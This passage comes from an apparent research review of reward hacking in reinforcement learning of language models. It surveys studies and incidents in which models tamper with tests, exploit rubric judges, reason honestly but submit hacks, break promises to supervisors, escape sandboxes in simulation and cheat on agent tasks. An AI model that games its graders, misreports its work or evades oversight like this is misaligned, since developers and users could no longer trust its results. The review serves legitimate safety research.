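This policy tampered with the tests from the first step, so it hardly had to search for the exploit. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied an exploit that was much rarer at the start. They trained Qwen3-4B on similar problems with a similar loophole and the same rewards. In an earlier version of the environment, the untrained model attempted the exploit in 0.09% of responses, or about once every four steps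 at 256 responses per step, and hacking took hold after about 80 to 100 steps of a 200-step run. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained for 400 steps with ten seeds, and hacks came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten runs. The lower starting rate probably explains part of why hacking took hold later than in the previous study, though the models also differed.

Both studies found that easier problems protect against hacking. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering. Llama-3.2 solved fewer and still ended up hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, and the lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over in both models. Wong and colleagues compared a hard set of problems, on which the untrained model scored 20%, with an easy set on which it scored 49%. Only six of ten runs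 on the easy set ended in hacking, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average.

### Gold reward can fall before the takeover

In a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, gold reward began to fall about 60 steps before exploits became common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained the model on programming contest problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite that was vulnerable to three kinds of exploit. A complete suite provided the gold reward. A response counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and less than 0.1 on the complete suite.

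The researchers also looked for precursors of hacking. They showed each checkpoint a fixed set of programs and asked whether each program was correct, whether the proxy tests would accept it and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the answers. The main events came in this order:

| Approximate step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | The policy's judgments of correctness pass the threshold score |
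| 47 | Its predictions of what the tests accept pass the threshold |
| 100 | Gold reward peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | Its explanations of how to exploit the tests pass the threshold |
| 164 | Hacks reach 25% of responses and stay above it |
| 180 | Hacks make up about 40% of responses |
| Late in the run | Hacks level off near 65%, proxy reward reaches 0.86 and gold reward falls to 0.12 |

Before hacks took over, more and more programs did well on the incomplete tests but only moderately well on the complete ones. This resembles the gradual account, while the later takeover by recognizable exploits resembles the sudden one. But 25% is a high threshold for onset, so hacks may have contributed to the early decline before reaching it. The curves also average several runs, which may have made the takeover look more gradual than it was in individual runs.

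Beigi and colleagues show an exploit from step 40, long before the policy's explanations passed the threshold, and the policy's reasoning presented that exploit as a correct solution. The order of the precursors therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy has to understand a loophole before it can exploit it. When they asked about a fixed set of hacks, the policy treated 82% of them as correct in its reasoning at step 40 but only 14% at step 200. This fits a process in which random sampling produces the first exploits and the policy describes them accurately only later.

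The precursors still gave useful warning. At about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking, the policy began to score highly on all three questions for more than 35% of known hacks. Checkpoints that had high scores but hacked in fewer than 5% of responses had an average hack rate of 37% twenty steps later. The method requires examples of hacks to ask about, so it may be less useful for exploits that nobody has anticipated.

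Beigi and colleagues then copied the policy at step 180 and continued training it with different rewards. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the policy concentrated on the remaining one, which appeared in 49% to 61% of responses within 60 steps. Training on the gold reward cut hacking from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and eventually to 3%. But when they restored the faulty proxy, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

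This rebound gives a rough test of the growth equations. Going from 3% to 25% in 22 steps means the log-odds rose by about 0.11 per step. If they had risen at that rate throughout the original run, only about one response in two million would have been a hack at step 40, and the researchers would have been very unlikely to find one. Growth was therefore probably slower while hacks were rare, as plain policy gradient predicts. The policy's earlier training with exploits could also have made the rebound faster.

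### A few bad examples in earlier training

Some models acquire a tendency to hack before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a number game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model submits its answer in a program file alongside a test file, and can cheat by changing the problem or the test. Checking the arithmetic against the original problem gives an exact gold reward.

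Only two of eight models learned to hack when trained directly with GRPO. The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, a common way of filtering training data, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning several had begun to exploit the tests. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached hack rates of 80% to 90% during training. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

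A test of three small models suggests that this kind of resistance can depend on how many hacks the fine-tuning data contains. With 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, hacking generally started later when the share was lower. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models whose hacking rate had stayed below 20%, now reached about 80% at every share. In the two Qwen models, the 5% share also made hacking level off at a lower rate, about 19% in one and 40% in the other, compared with roughly 45% to 52% at the higher shares.

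In the simple growth equations, the starting rate affects only how long an exploit takes to spread, so they can explain the delays but not the different plateaus. Fine-tuning may also have changed which exploit the policy used, or how readily that exploit transferred to new problems. In the main experiment, a model that had seen cheating examples almost always disabled the test, while one that learned to hack without them changed the target number to match an answer it could compute.

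These takeovers were fast, but their exact speed is uncertain because Khalifa and colleagues smoothed the curves with a rolling average, which stretches out any sudden change. They also show one curve per model, so the differences between models might partly reflect variation between runs.

### Available exploits that hardly spread

A policy may fail to learn an exploit even when one is available on every problem. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier. Some exploits were as simple as adding a particular comment, and the prompts contained enough hints to work them out. The researchers trained mainly Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tried different settings and mixtures of exploits, and sometimes gave the policy feedback on its first attempt. Unless they asked the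 models to look for exploits, hacking grew very slowly, if at all.

In EleutherAI's example run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even this gap overstates how often the model seemed to exploit the tests deliberately, because many of the programs that produced it were real attempts at the problem whose bugs the weak tests missed. A small, steadily growing gap like this looks like gradual decline.

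By contrast, Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B policy learned to hack in every run on the hard problems. One likely reason is that a single exploit worked on all of their problems, so each success reinforced behaviour that was useful everywhere, while EleutherAI's policy had to learn many different exploits. EleutherAI also suspected that Qwen3 models do not readily generalize a tendency to hack, and tested this by fine-tuning models on 13 exploit types and measuring their use of 13 others. When not asked to hack, Qwen3-32B exploited the new problems less than 5% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When asked to hack, both succeeded about 35% of the time, so Qwen could find the exploits but was much less inclined to use them.

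In a follow-up, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and tracked how exploits spread. Exploits of types absent from the training examples rose from 0.03% of responses at the first checkpoint to 1.1% at checkpoint 25, 35% at checkpoint 76 and 61% at checkpoint 228. Four of these types did not appear in the samples before checkpoint 25. Exploits can therefore increase slowly at first and then rapidly without any reward feedback.

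The early exploits often looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning for 62.5% of successful exploits contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", but by checkpoint 44 that share had fallen to 16.7%. Beigi and colleagues saw the same change during reinforcement learning. Searching the reasoning for signs of intent could therefore miss the first exploits.

### How rarity affects the delay

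Researchers can control how often an exploit occurs at the start of training by rewarding an arbitrary word. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes 100-step runs with Llama-3.2-1B in which the policy received a hidden reward for using a chosen word. In one set of runs, the policy had to write a story about an ancient forest.

| Rewarded word | Responses containing it before training | Step at which it reached half of responses |
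|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | After 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Among the more common words, rarity added little delay. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took only seven more steps, which is the kind of fixed delay that the replicator equation predicts. "Tuesday" was ten times rarer than "midnight" and took more than five times as long, which is much closer to the proportional delay under plain policy gradient.

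The results for rare words are rough. The three lowest rates match one, two and three occurrences in 640 responses, so their true order could easily be different. The words also differed in more than their starting rates. "Copper" fits naturally into a forest story, but rewarding "Tuesday" changed the stories and made several unrelated words more common.

In other runs, the policy was rewarded for using the word "silver" and also had to follow visible writing instructions. The word was rare at first, then rose to about half of responses over roughly 20 steps, and later appeared in nearly all of them. It reached half of responses after 38 steps when the visible task was almost impossible, 47 when the task was trivial, and 77 when the policy could steadily improve at it. This qualifies the advice to use easier problems, because a policy that has already mastered a task can't raise its score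 further through honest work, and the exploit may be the only way left to do so.

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to appear but never safe. Its experiments support "slow to appear" better than "never safe", because even the rarest word it tested appeared about once in every 640 responses.

### Hacking that levels off

In the growth equations, an exploit that always earns more than an honest attempt eventually takes over almost all responses. Measured hack rates often level off well below that, as in the 65% plateau that Beigi and colleagues saw. One reason may be that the policy can still solve some problems honestly. If the exploit and an honest solution both earn full reward on a problem, the reward does not favor either one.

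The definition of a hack can also hide how far an exploit has spread. In the 200-step version of the LeetCode experiment with Qwen3-4B, hacks made up about 79% of responses on the evaluation problems. In another 14%, the policy replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so these responses did not count as hacks. In total, the policy tampered with the tests in about 93% of responses.

An average over seeds can also level off below 100% because some policies have switched to hacking and others have not. Wong and colleagues saw this when they extended their runs on easy problems from 400 to 800 steps and each run's hack rate barely changed. This is good evidence that training length does not explain the split at step 400, but weaker evidence about what would happen over thousands of steps. Only four runs had avoided hacking. If each had a one-in-four chance of switching during the extra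 400 steps, there would still be a 32% chance that none did.

### Judges that score against a rubric

The clearest gradual failure comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which used a judge and a rubric instead of tests. Qwen2.5-7B answered medical and science questions, and the judge decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Three stronger models from different families then marked the same answers against the same criteria. If the training judge marked a criterion as met and all three models disagreed, that indicated *verifier failure*. The three models also compared answers without the rubric, to detect *rubric failure*.

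Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that three outside judges rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Some of the rise with the weak judge could have occurred without worse exploitation, because mistakes make up a larger share of newly accepted criteria once real improvement slows. But the training reward kept rising after the outside judges' scores had levelled off, so exploitation also contributed.

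On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, a slow decline rather than a collapse. The study used one seed per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown. However, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same increase in wrongly credited criteria.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by type of mistake. In about a third, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer had not stated, and in most of the rest it checked only that the answer was on the right broad topic. These proportions hardly changed during training, even as the number of mistakes grew. This is what we would expect if the decline were gradual, although a single habit, such as covering as many topics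 as possible, could cause all three types.

A stronger judge did not correct the flaws in the rubric. After medical training with that judge, the outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, and they contained more incorrect claims. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so the policy could score higher by writing longer answers with more claims. Even three strong judges would miss the decline in quality here if they scored only against the rubric.

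The study also tested a warning signal that needs no outside judge. The researchers showed the policy the rubric, had it write an answer, and measured how probable that answer was for the same policy without the rubric. As training teaches the policy to meet the criteria unprompted, this probability should move closer to the probability with the rubric. The signal's correlation with the outside judges' scores was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of them. That makes it helpful for detecting a slow decline, but too coarse to catch an exploit that takes over within 20 or 40 steps.

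### Exploits that come in degrees

Wong and colleagues also saw hacking develop gradually in two tasks other than coding. In one, the policy answered medical questions and got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, it wrote short biographies and earned separate rewards for accuracy, detail and quality. As it learned to add more facts, its accuracy fell.

The biography reward shows why this kind of hack can grow gradually. The accuracy score is the share of claims that are true, and the detail score is the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1. A biography with eight claims, all true, gets 1 for accuracy and 0.53 for detail. One with 15 claims, of which only nine are true, gets 0.6 and 1, so its total is slightly higher. The policy can move one claim at a time from the first kind of biography to the second, and each small change can earn a little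 more reward.

Tampering with tests is usually all or nothing, even when the reward is graded. In the coding task, Wong and colleagues tried giving credit for each test passed instead of requiring all of them. Hacking took hold slightly later, but the difference was not statistically significant. A finer-grained reward therefore does not guarantee a gradual failure. It may matter more whether the exploit itself can be partial, though these experiments did not vary that directly.

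Judges can also have specific loopholes, like those in tests. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studied rubric judges with planted biases. Gupta and Joshi report on eight planted biases. Policies exploited six of them, the fastest after 68 steps and the slowest after 478, so a 400-step run would have missed the slowest. They never exploited the other two. Policies tended to take longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

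### A logic verifier that accepts a list

A logic experiment falls between the two accounts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that distinguished them, such as "trains with a red car go east". The weak verifier checked only whether the answer labelled each train correctly, so a policy could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stricter verifier renamed the trains before checking, so a list of the old names would fail but a rule about red cars would still work.

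The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps with each verifier. When they trained against the weak verifier, the two verifiers' scores rose together until about step 250, then separated sharply as the weak verifier's score kept rising and the stricter one's levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When they trained against the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

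The divergence began at a clear point, then widened gradually for 250 steps. Gold reward stalled instead of falling. If every answer scored either 0 or 10, about 35% of answers were exploiting the weak verifier by the end. One run per verifier is too few to tell whether step 250 is typical.

Differences between tasks could explain the slow widening. When Helff and colleagues tested finished models, they found 40 of these shortcuts in the easier half of the tasks and 458 in the harder half. The gap might therefore average over abrupt takeovers that happened at different times on different tasks, as in the earlier example of ten loopholes. Plotting the training scores separately for each difficulty level would test this.

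Helff and colleagues also compared two released models with 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 used no shortcuts on 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same training setup but more reinforcement learning, used 13. The number is small, but it suggests that exploits can appear with further training even when an earlier checkpoint shows no sign of them.

### Run lengths and results

The experiments differ in so many ways that their shapes cannot serve as votes for either account.

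| Study | Grader | Steps | Runs | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Tang | Tests the policy can replace | More than 25 | 5 seeds per model | Failed hacking, a retreat, then a fast takeover |
| Beigi and colleagues | Incomplete tests with three loopholes | About 200 | Average of several runs | Gold reward peaks near step 100; sustained hacking from 164 |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Tests the policy can replace | 400; 800 on easy problems | 10 seeds | All runs hack on hard problems, 6 of 10 on easy ones |
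| Wong and colleagues, other tasks | Medical judge; biography scores | 400; 200 | 10 seeds each | Progressive |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Tests the policy can change | A few hundred | One curve per model | Fast in some models, little or none in others |
| EleutherAI | 26 types of faulty verifier | Not stated | Not stated | Very slow growth, if any |
| Prime Intellect | Hidden reward for a word | 100 | One result per setting | Flat, then a rise over about 20 steps |
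| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Judge with a rubric | At least 450 | 1 seed per setting | Gradual |
| Planted biases reported by Gupta and Joshi | Biased judges | At least 478 | 8 biases | Onset at 68 to 478 steps; two never exploited |
| Helff and colleagues | Logic verifier | About 500 | 1 run per verifier | Clear start near step 250, then a gradually widening gap |

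Most of the fast takeovers came from recognizable exploits of tests, while most of the gradual declines came from rubric judges and graded scores. Experimental design partly explains this pattern. Researchers who study tampering usually choose a loophole that a small model can find in a run within their budget, and an experiment whose exploit took several thousand steps to emerge would look like a failure.

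Nearly all of these runs lasted only hundreds of steps. If an exploit that starts out ten times rarer needs ten times as many steps to take over, then an exploit that starts in one response per thousand and takes over at step 100 would take over at about step 1,000 if it started in one per ten thousand. None of the experiments in the table ran long enough to show the later takeover.

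## Production training runs and runs of thousands of steps

Companies train their large models for far longer than the few hundred steps of most controlled experiments, but they seldom publish the training curves. Outsiders know about these production runs mainly from short accounts that developers wrote after something had gone wrong. A few open projects have trained small models for a thousand steps or more and described what they changed along the way.

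### The three days that Anthropic discarded

The most informative account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour and changed the environments to keep the model from learning it again.

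The two habits fit different accounts of reward hacking. A note to a reviewer is a recognizable trick, which Anthropic traces to environments whose prompts included a reviewer. The habit then spread to tasks without one, as can happen when all responses depend on the same parameters. Caveats can increase gradually because a policy can add them one at a time, much as the biography-writing policy in the earlier experiment could add doubtful facts.

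If the earlier checkpoint had neither habit, both became noticeable within three days. But Anthropic gives no step counts, frequencies or curves, so the habits could have taken over within 50 steps or increased steadily over several hundred. It is also unclear whether the model's work on the tasks got worse.

A checkpoint can look clean when a habit has already started to spread. Suppose reviewers notice a habit once it reaches 5% of responses, and its log-odds have been rising by 0.1 per step. Sixty steps earlier, the policy would have used it in about 0.013% of responses, and a sample of 1,000 responses would have had an 88% chance of containing no examples. If training resumed from that checkpoint with nothing changed, the habit would be back at 5% after another 60 steps, so the environments have to change too. Rolling back may still be safer than training the habit away. When Beigi and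 colleagues trained hacking away and then restored the faulty reward, the hacking returned much faster than it had first appeared.

Anthropic also says that it noticed only late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to hack rewards. The late detection doesn't establish when the hacking began, since it may have started late or gone unnoticed for most of the run. By spring 2026 the company had automated its review of environments, but it was producing new ones faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments. That figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share with a working exploit was probably lower.

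Anthropic found that environments a model can exploit, or can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. This fits the earlier analysis of GRPO, in which the policy can learn only an exploit from a prompt it never solves honestly.

### Models that already know the exploits

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied hacking in the company's real coding environments. They first told the model about the available hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its earlier training. The model learned to hack during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved on evaluations unrelated to coding, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Because the researchers told the model about the hacks, the experiment can't show how long a model would take to discover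 one in an ordinary production run.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. It used programming contest problems with three planted loopholes and four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. In one version, the researchers trained each model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. The documents taught the models about the hacks but mostly did not make the models more inclined to use them. The Olmo models still learned to hack in all four of their runs, while the GPT-OSS models did not in any of their four. When the prompt also described the hacks, every model learned to use them.

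The researchers therefore could not use a low hacking rate before training to predict which models would end up hacking. The Olmo and GPT-OSS models were given the same documents, so knowledge of the exploits did not explain the difference between them either.

A KL penalty gave little protection against hacking. In another version of the experiment, Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt, asked the models not to use them, and tried penalties of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four models learned to hack under most of these penalties. One 32-billion-parameter Olmo run learned to hack and later stopped, which fits neither a smooth decline nor a permanent switch to hacking. With the highest penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often reasoned towards an honest solution and then submitted a hack, so a developer who monitored its reasoning for early signs of hacking would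 have missed many cases.

The wider misbehaviour was less consistent than the hacking. In the worst run, the model framed a colleague 71% of the time when tested for this, but in many runs where it learned to hack, it showed little misalignment elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also found hacks that depended on context and generalized very little beyond seeking easy reward.

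Anthropic later ran a more direct test of leaving exploits in place. It trained a large model on 80 real environments that a model had hacked in an actual training run or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several released models, did nothing as severe. The experiment is good evidence that hacking in production environments can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. But it is a poor guide to how fast that change would come in a normal run, which would mix environments with known defects among many sound ones.

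### A tendency that grows across checkpoints

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence of gradual change in a production-scale run. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards, and measures it at several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training.

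Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of their study, explains that a model could reward hack without reasoning about rewards, for example by learning to skip difficult tests automatically. A reward-seeker might behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

To measure the tendency, they wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and academic papers, describing what the grader prefers. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In a second set, these preferences are swapped. They then fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on each set and compared the code that the copies wrote. If R is the rate at which a copy uses feature f, G is the grader and D is the other party, the gap is

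Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Setting the grader against another party is essential, because a model that learned only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too. The researchers put the information into fine-tuning documents because models often recognize a stated grader preference in a prompt as a test.

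The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, rose from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed flat or changed much less. This is evidence that later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

The largest reported change involved honesty. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish.

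| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Two checkpoints show that the tendency grew but not whether it grew smoothly. The coding results cover more checkpoints, but they average over many evaluations, and the strength of the trend varied between them. Several abrupt changes could produce the same upward slope, as with the ten loopholes in the earlier example. Explicit reasoning about graders, a more overt sign of the tendency, changed little. On the targeted evaluations, Højmark and colleagues found it in 30% to 32% of transcripts from the two o3 checkpoints they examined.

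They cite similar evidence from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Measurements inside the model differed between more and less hackable environments, and the difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell.

A slow rise in reward-seeking could make a later, sudden failure more likely. This rise need not lower gold reward while the grader rewards what developers want. If training then adds an environment with a flawed grader, a strongly reward-seeking policy may exploit it almost at once, because it has already learned to pursue what the grader rewards. The o3 results are consistent with this sequence, but nobody has yet observed the whole sequence in a single run.

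The trend may also be specific to certain models or training methods. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from before and after verifier-based reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have rewarded it less for tracking a grader, or the fine-tuning may not have instilled the beliefs strongly enough. Either way, verifier-based training does not automatically produce the rise.

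Although vigji found no increase in reward-seeking, other behaviours related to testing changed as Olmo trained for longer. Olmo 3.1 received about three more weeks of reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, on the same data. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that this roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter model remarked that it might be taking a test. Such remarks were rare in pretraining, increased with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during direct preference optimization and rose again with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 also took shortcuts on a few of Helff and colleagues' logic tasks, whereas Olmo 3 took none.

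### Long runs in the open

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives an unusually detailed history of a long run. The company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. The paper refers to stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but the computing budget suggests far fewer steps as defined here. The run took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly 500 hours. Each batch had 256 prompts with 16 responses each, so completing 100,000 batches in that time would have meant processing 4,096 responses every 18 seconds. A batch time of 5 to 15 minutes seems more realistic and would give a total of 2,000 to 6,000 steps.

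NVIDIA divided the training into eight successive runs and intervened when something went wrong or progress stalled.

| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Began without instruction-following tasks | Scores rose, then training became unstable and validation scores fell |
| 2 | Reset the reference policy | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | Responses suddenly became much longer, mostly because the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
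| 4 and 5 | Penalized responses that did not end properly | Responses became slightly shorter, and gains later levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Doubled the responses per prompt, with two resets | Scores and response length rose |
| 8 | Doubled the maximum length and returned to 16 responses per prompt | The model adapted quickly, with small further gains |

An exploit probably didn't cause the decline in run 1. A reset replaces the reference policy used in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimizer, but it doesn't close any loophole. If an exploit had caused the decline, it should have continued in run 2. The recovery is more consistent with an unstable optimizer or a loss of variety in the responses.

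The runaway length in run 3 looks more like a failure of the reward. A response that gave the right answer and then repeated it might still have passed the check, in which case the reward did not discourage repetition. The length increased suddenly, and changing the reward helped, as we would expect if the model had found an exploit. But if the reward merely failed to penalize repetition, the repetition was not an exploit in the strict sense.

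Neither failure shows whether a subtler exploit was spreading. NVIDIA tracked scores on held-out problems, which can reveal memorization, but a gold measure also needs a stricter way of checking answers. NVIDIA used the same verifier in training and evaluation for the logic puzzles, which had the largest gain, 54.8 percentage points. Much of that gain may reflect real skill, but a policy that had learned to fool the verifier would also have scored higher. In mathematics, the reward accepted an answer if either of two checkers did. This accepts more of the correct answers that one checker wrongly rejects, but it also accepts every wrong answer that either checker accepts.

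Some settings that keep a long run productive could also help exploits spread. NVIDIA used a variant of GRPO that stops reinforcing a response in a given step once its probability has risen by a set fraction. It raised that limit to 40%, while keeping the limit on decreases at 20%, so that unlikely responses could become common faster. The higher limit applies to exploits too. An exploit that grew by 40% per step would go from 0.01% of responses to half of them in 26 steps, compared with 47 steps at 20%, although real training follows the limit only loosely.

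Resetting the reference policy also raises the limit that a KL penalty places on how common an exploit can become. With a fixed reference policy and a penalty of strength β, the exploit's log-odds can rise by at most Δ/β, where Δ is its reward advantage. Each reset allows another rise of up to Δ/β. If an exploit starts at 0.01% of responses, with Δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, its limit is 0.07% in the first stage, 3.9% in the third and 69% in the fifth. NVIDIA's penalty was only 0.0001, so on this calculation it would hardly have limited an exploit even without resets.

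Against a learned reward model, however, resetting the reference policy can improve true quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference policy and lowers the penalty to β/i in stage i. In theory both lead to the same policy, because i rises of Δ/β add up to one rise of Δ/(β/i). In practice resets did best, followed by the schedule and then a constant penalty. The suggested reason is that each reset keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model has already proved reliable.

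The same work does report gold reward for its 1,500-step summarization runs with a small model, Pythia 1B. Resetting less often gave a higher gold reward at a given KL distance. This is one of the few open results at that length with a separate measure of quality, but the runs used a reward model to score a single short reply, the setting in which earlier studies found smooth curves.

### The runs that nobody publishes

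Developers repair or abandon runs that fail, so published long runs are mostly ones that succeeded or were repaired. Suppose each stretch of 500 steps has an independent 20% chance (an invented figure) that an exploit takes over. Without intervention, a run of 4,000 steps would get through all eight stretches only 17% of the time. If the developer rolls back and repeats every stretch that fails, the final record will always show 4,000 clean steps and will omit an average of two failed stretches.

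A smooth curve from a production training run shows how quality changes when experienced staff watch the run and intervene. It doesn't show what would happen without them. NVIDIA's account is more useful than most because it includes the failures between the successful stages.

This filter probably removes more sudden failures than gradual ones. A jump in response length or a strange note to a reviewer gives staff a reason to stop a run, but a loss of a few points over several weeks may not, especially if the validation scores come from the training verifier. Incident reports have the opposite bias, since striking behaviour is easier to notice and describe than a slow loss of quality. Public counts of sudden and gradual failures are therefore weak evidence of how often each occurs.

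### How often released models cheat

Tests of released models show how much cheating remains after developers have filtered environments, rolled back runs and added safety training. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, by the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report on the results, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

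| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The UK AI Security Institute had found less variation in July 2026, when it tested five somewhat older models on cybersecurity tasks. It counted how often they tried to reach the goal by breaking the rules, such as by searching the internet for an existing solution. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the tests, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 at 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. With 475 attempts per OpenAI model, chance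 could explain the differences among those three, so they do not establish a trend across releases.

The institute attributes cheating largely to developers' particular training methods, including alignment training, and not just to a model's capability. The Gray Swan results fit this view, since some of the most capable models have the lowest cheating rates. These results also mean that a low rate at release is no evidence that hacking stayed rare during training.

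An average rate also hides how the cheating is distributed. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% could come from occasional cheating in all 25 scenarios, or from cheating nearly every time in one and hardly ever in the others. The second pattern would suggest that training had reinforced a specific exploit. Only the rates for each scenario could distinguish the two patterns.

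## Predicting which exploit is found and when

Measurements of how often a released model cheats come too late to change the run that trained it. Before a run starts, a developer can audit the verifier, sample the starting policy and train a few smaller models. Three groups have tried to make forecasts from this kind of information. Lyu and colleagues predict which of several known exploits will spread first, and roughly when. Deng and colleagues predict how the onset of hacking changes with the training settings. EleutherAI tries to estimate how often a model uses an exploit that is still too rare to appear in ordinary samples.

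### Ranking exploits by exposure

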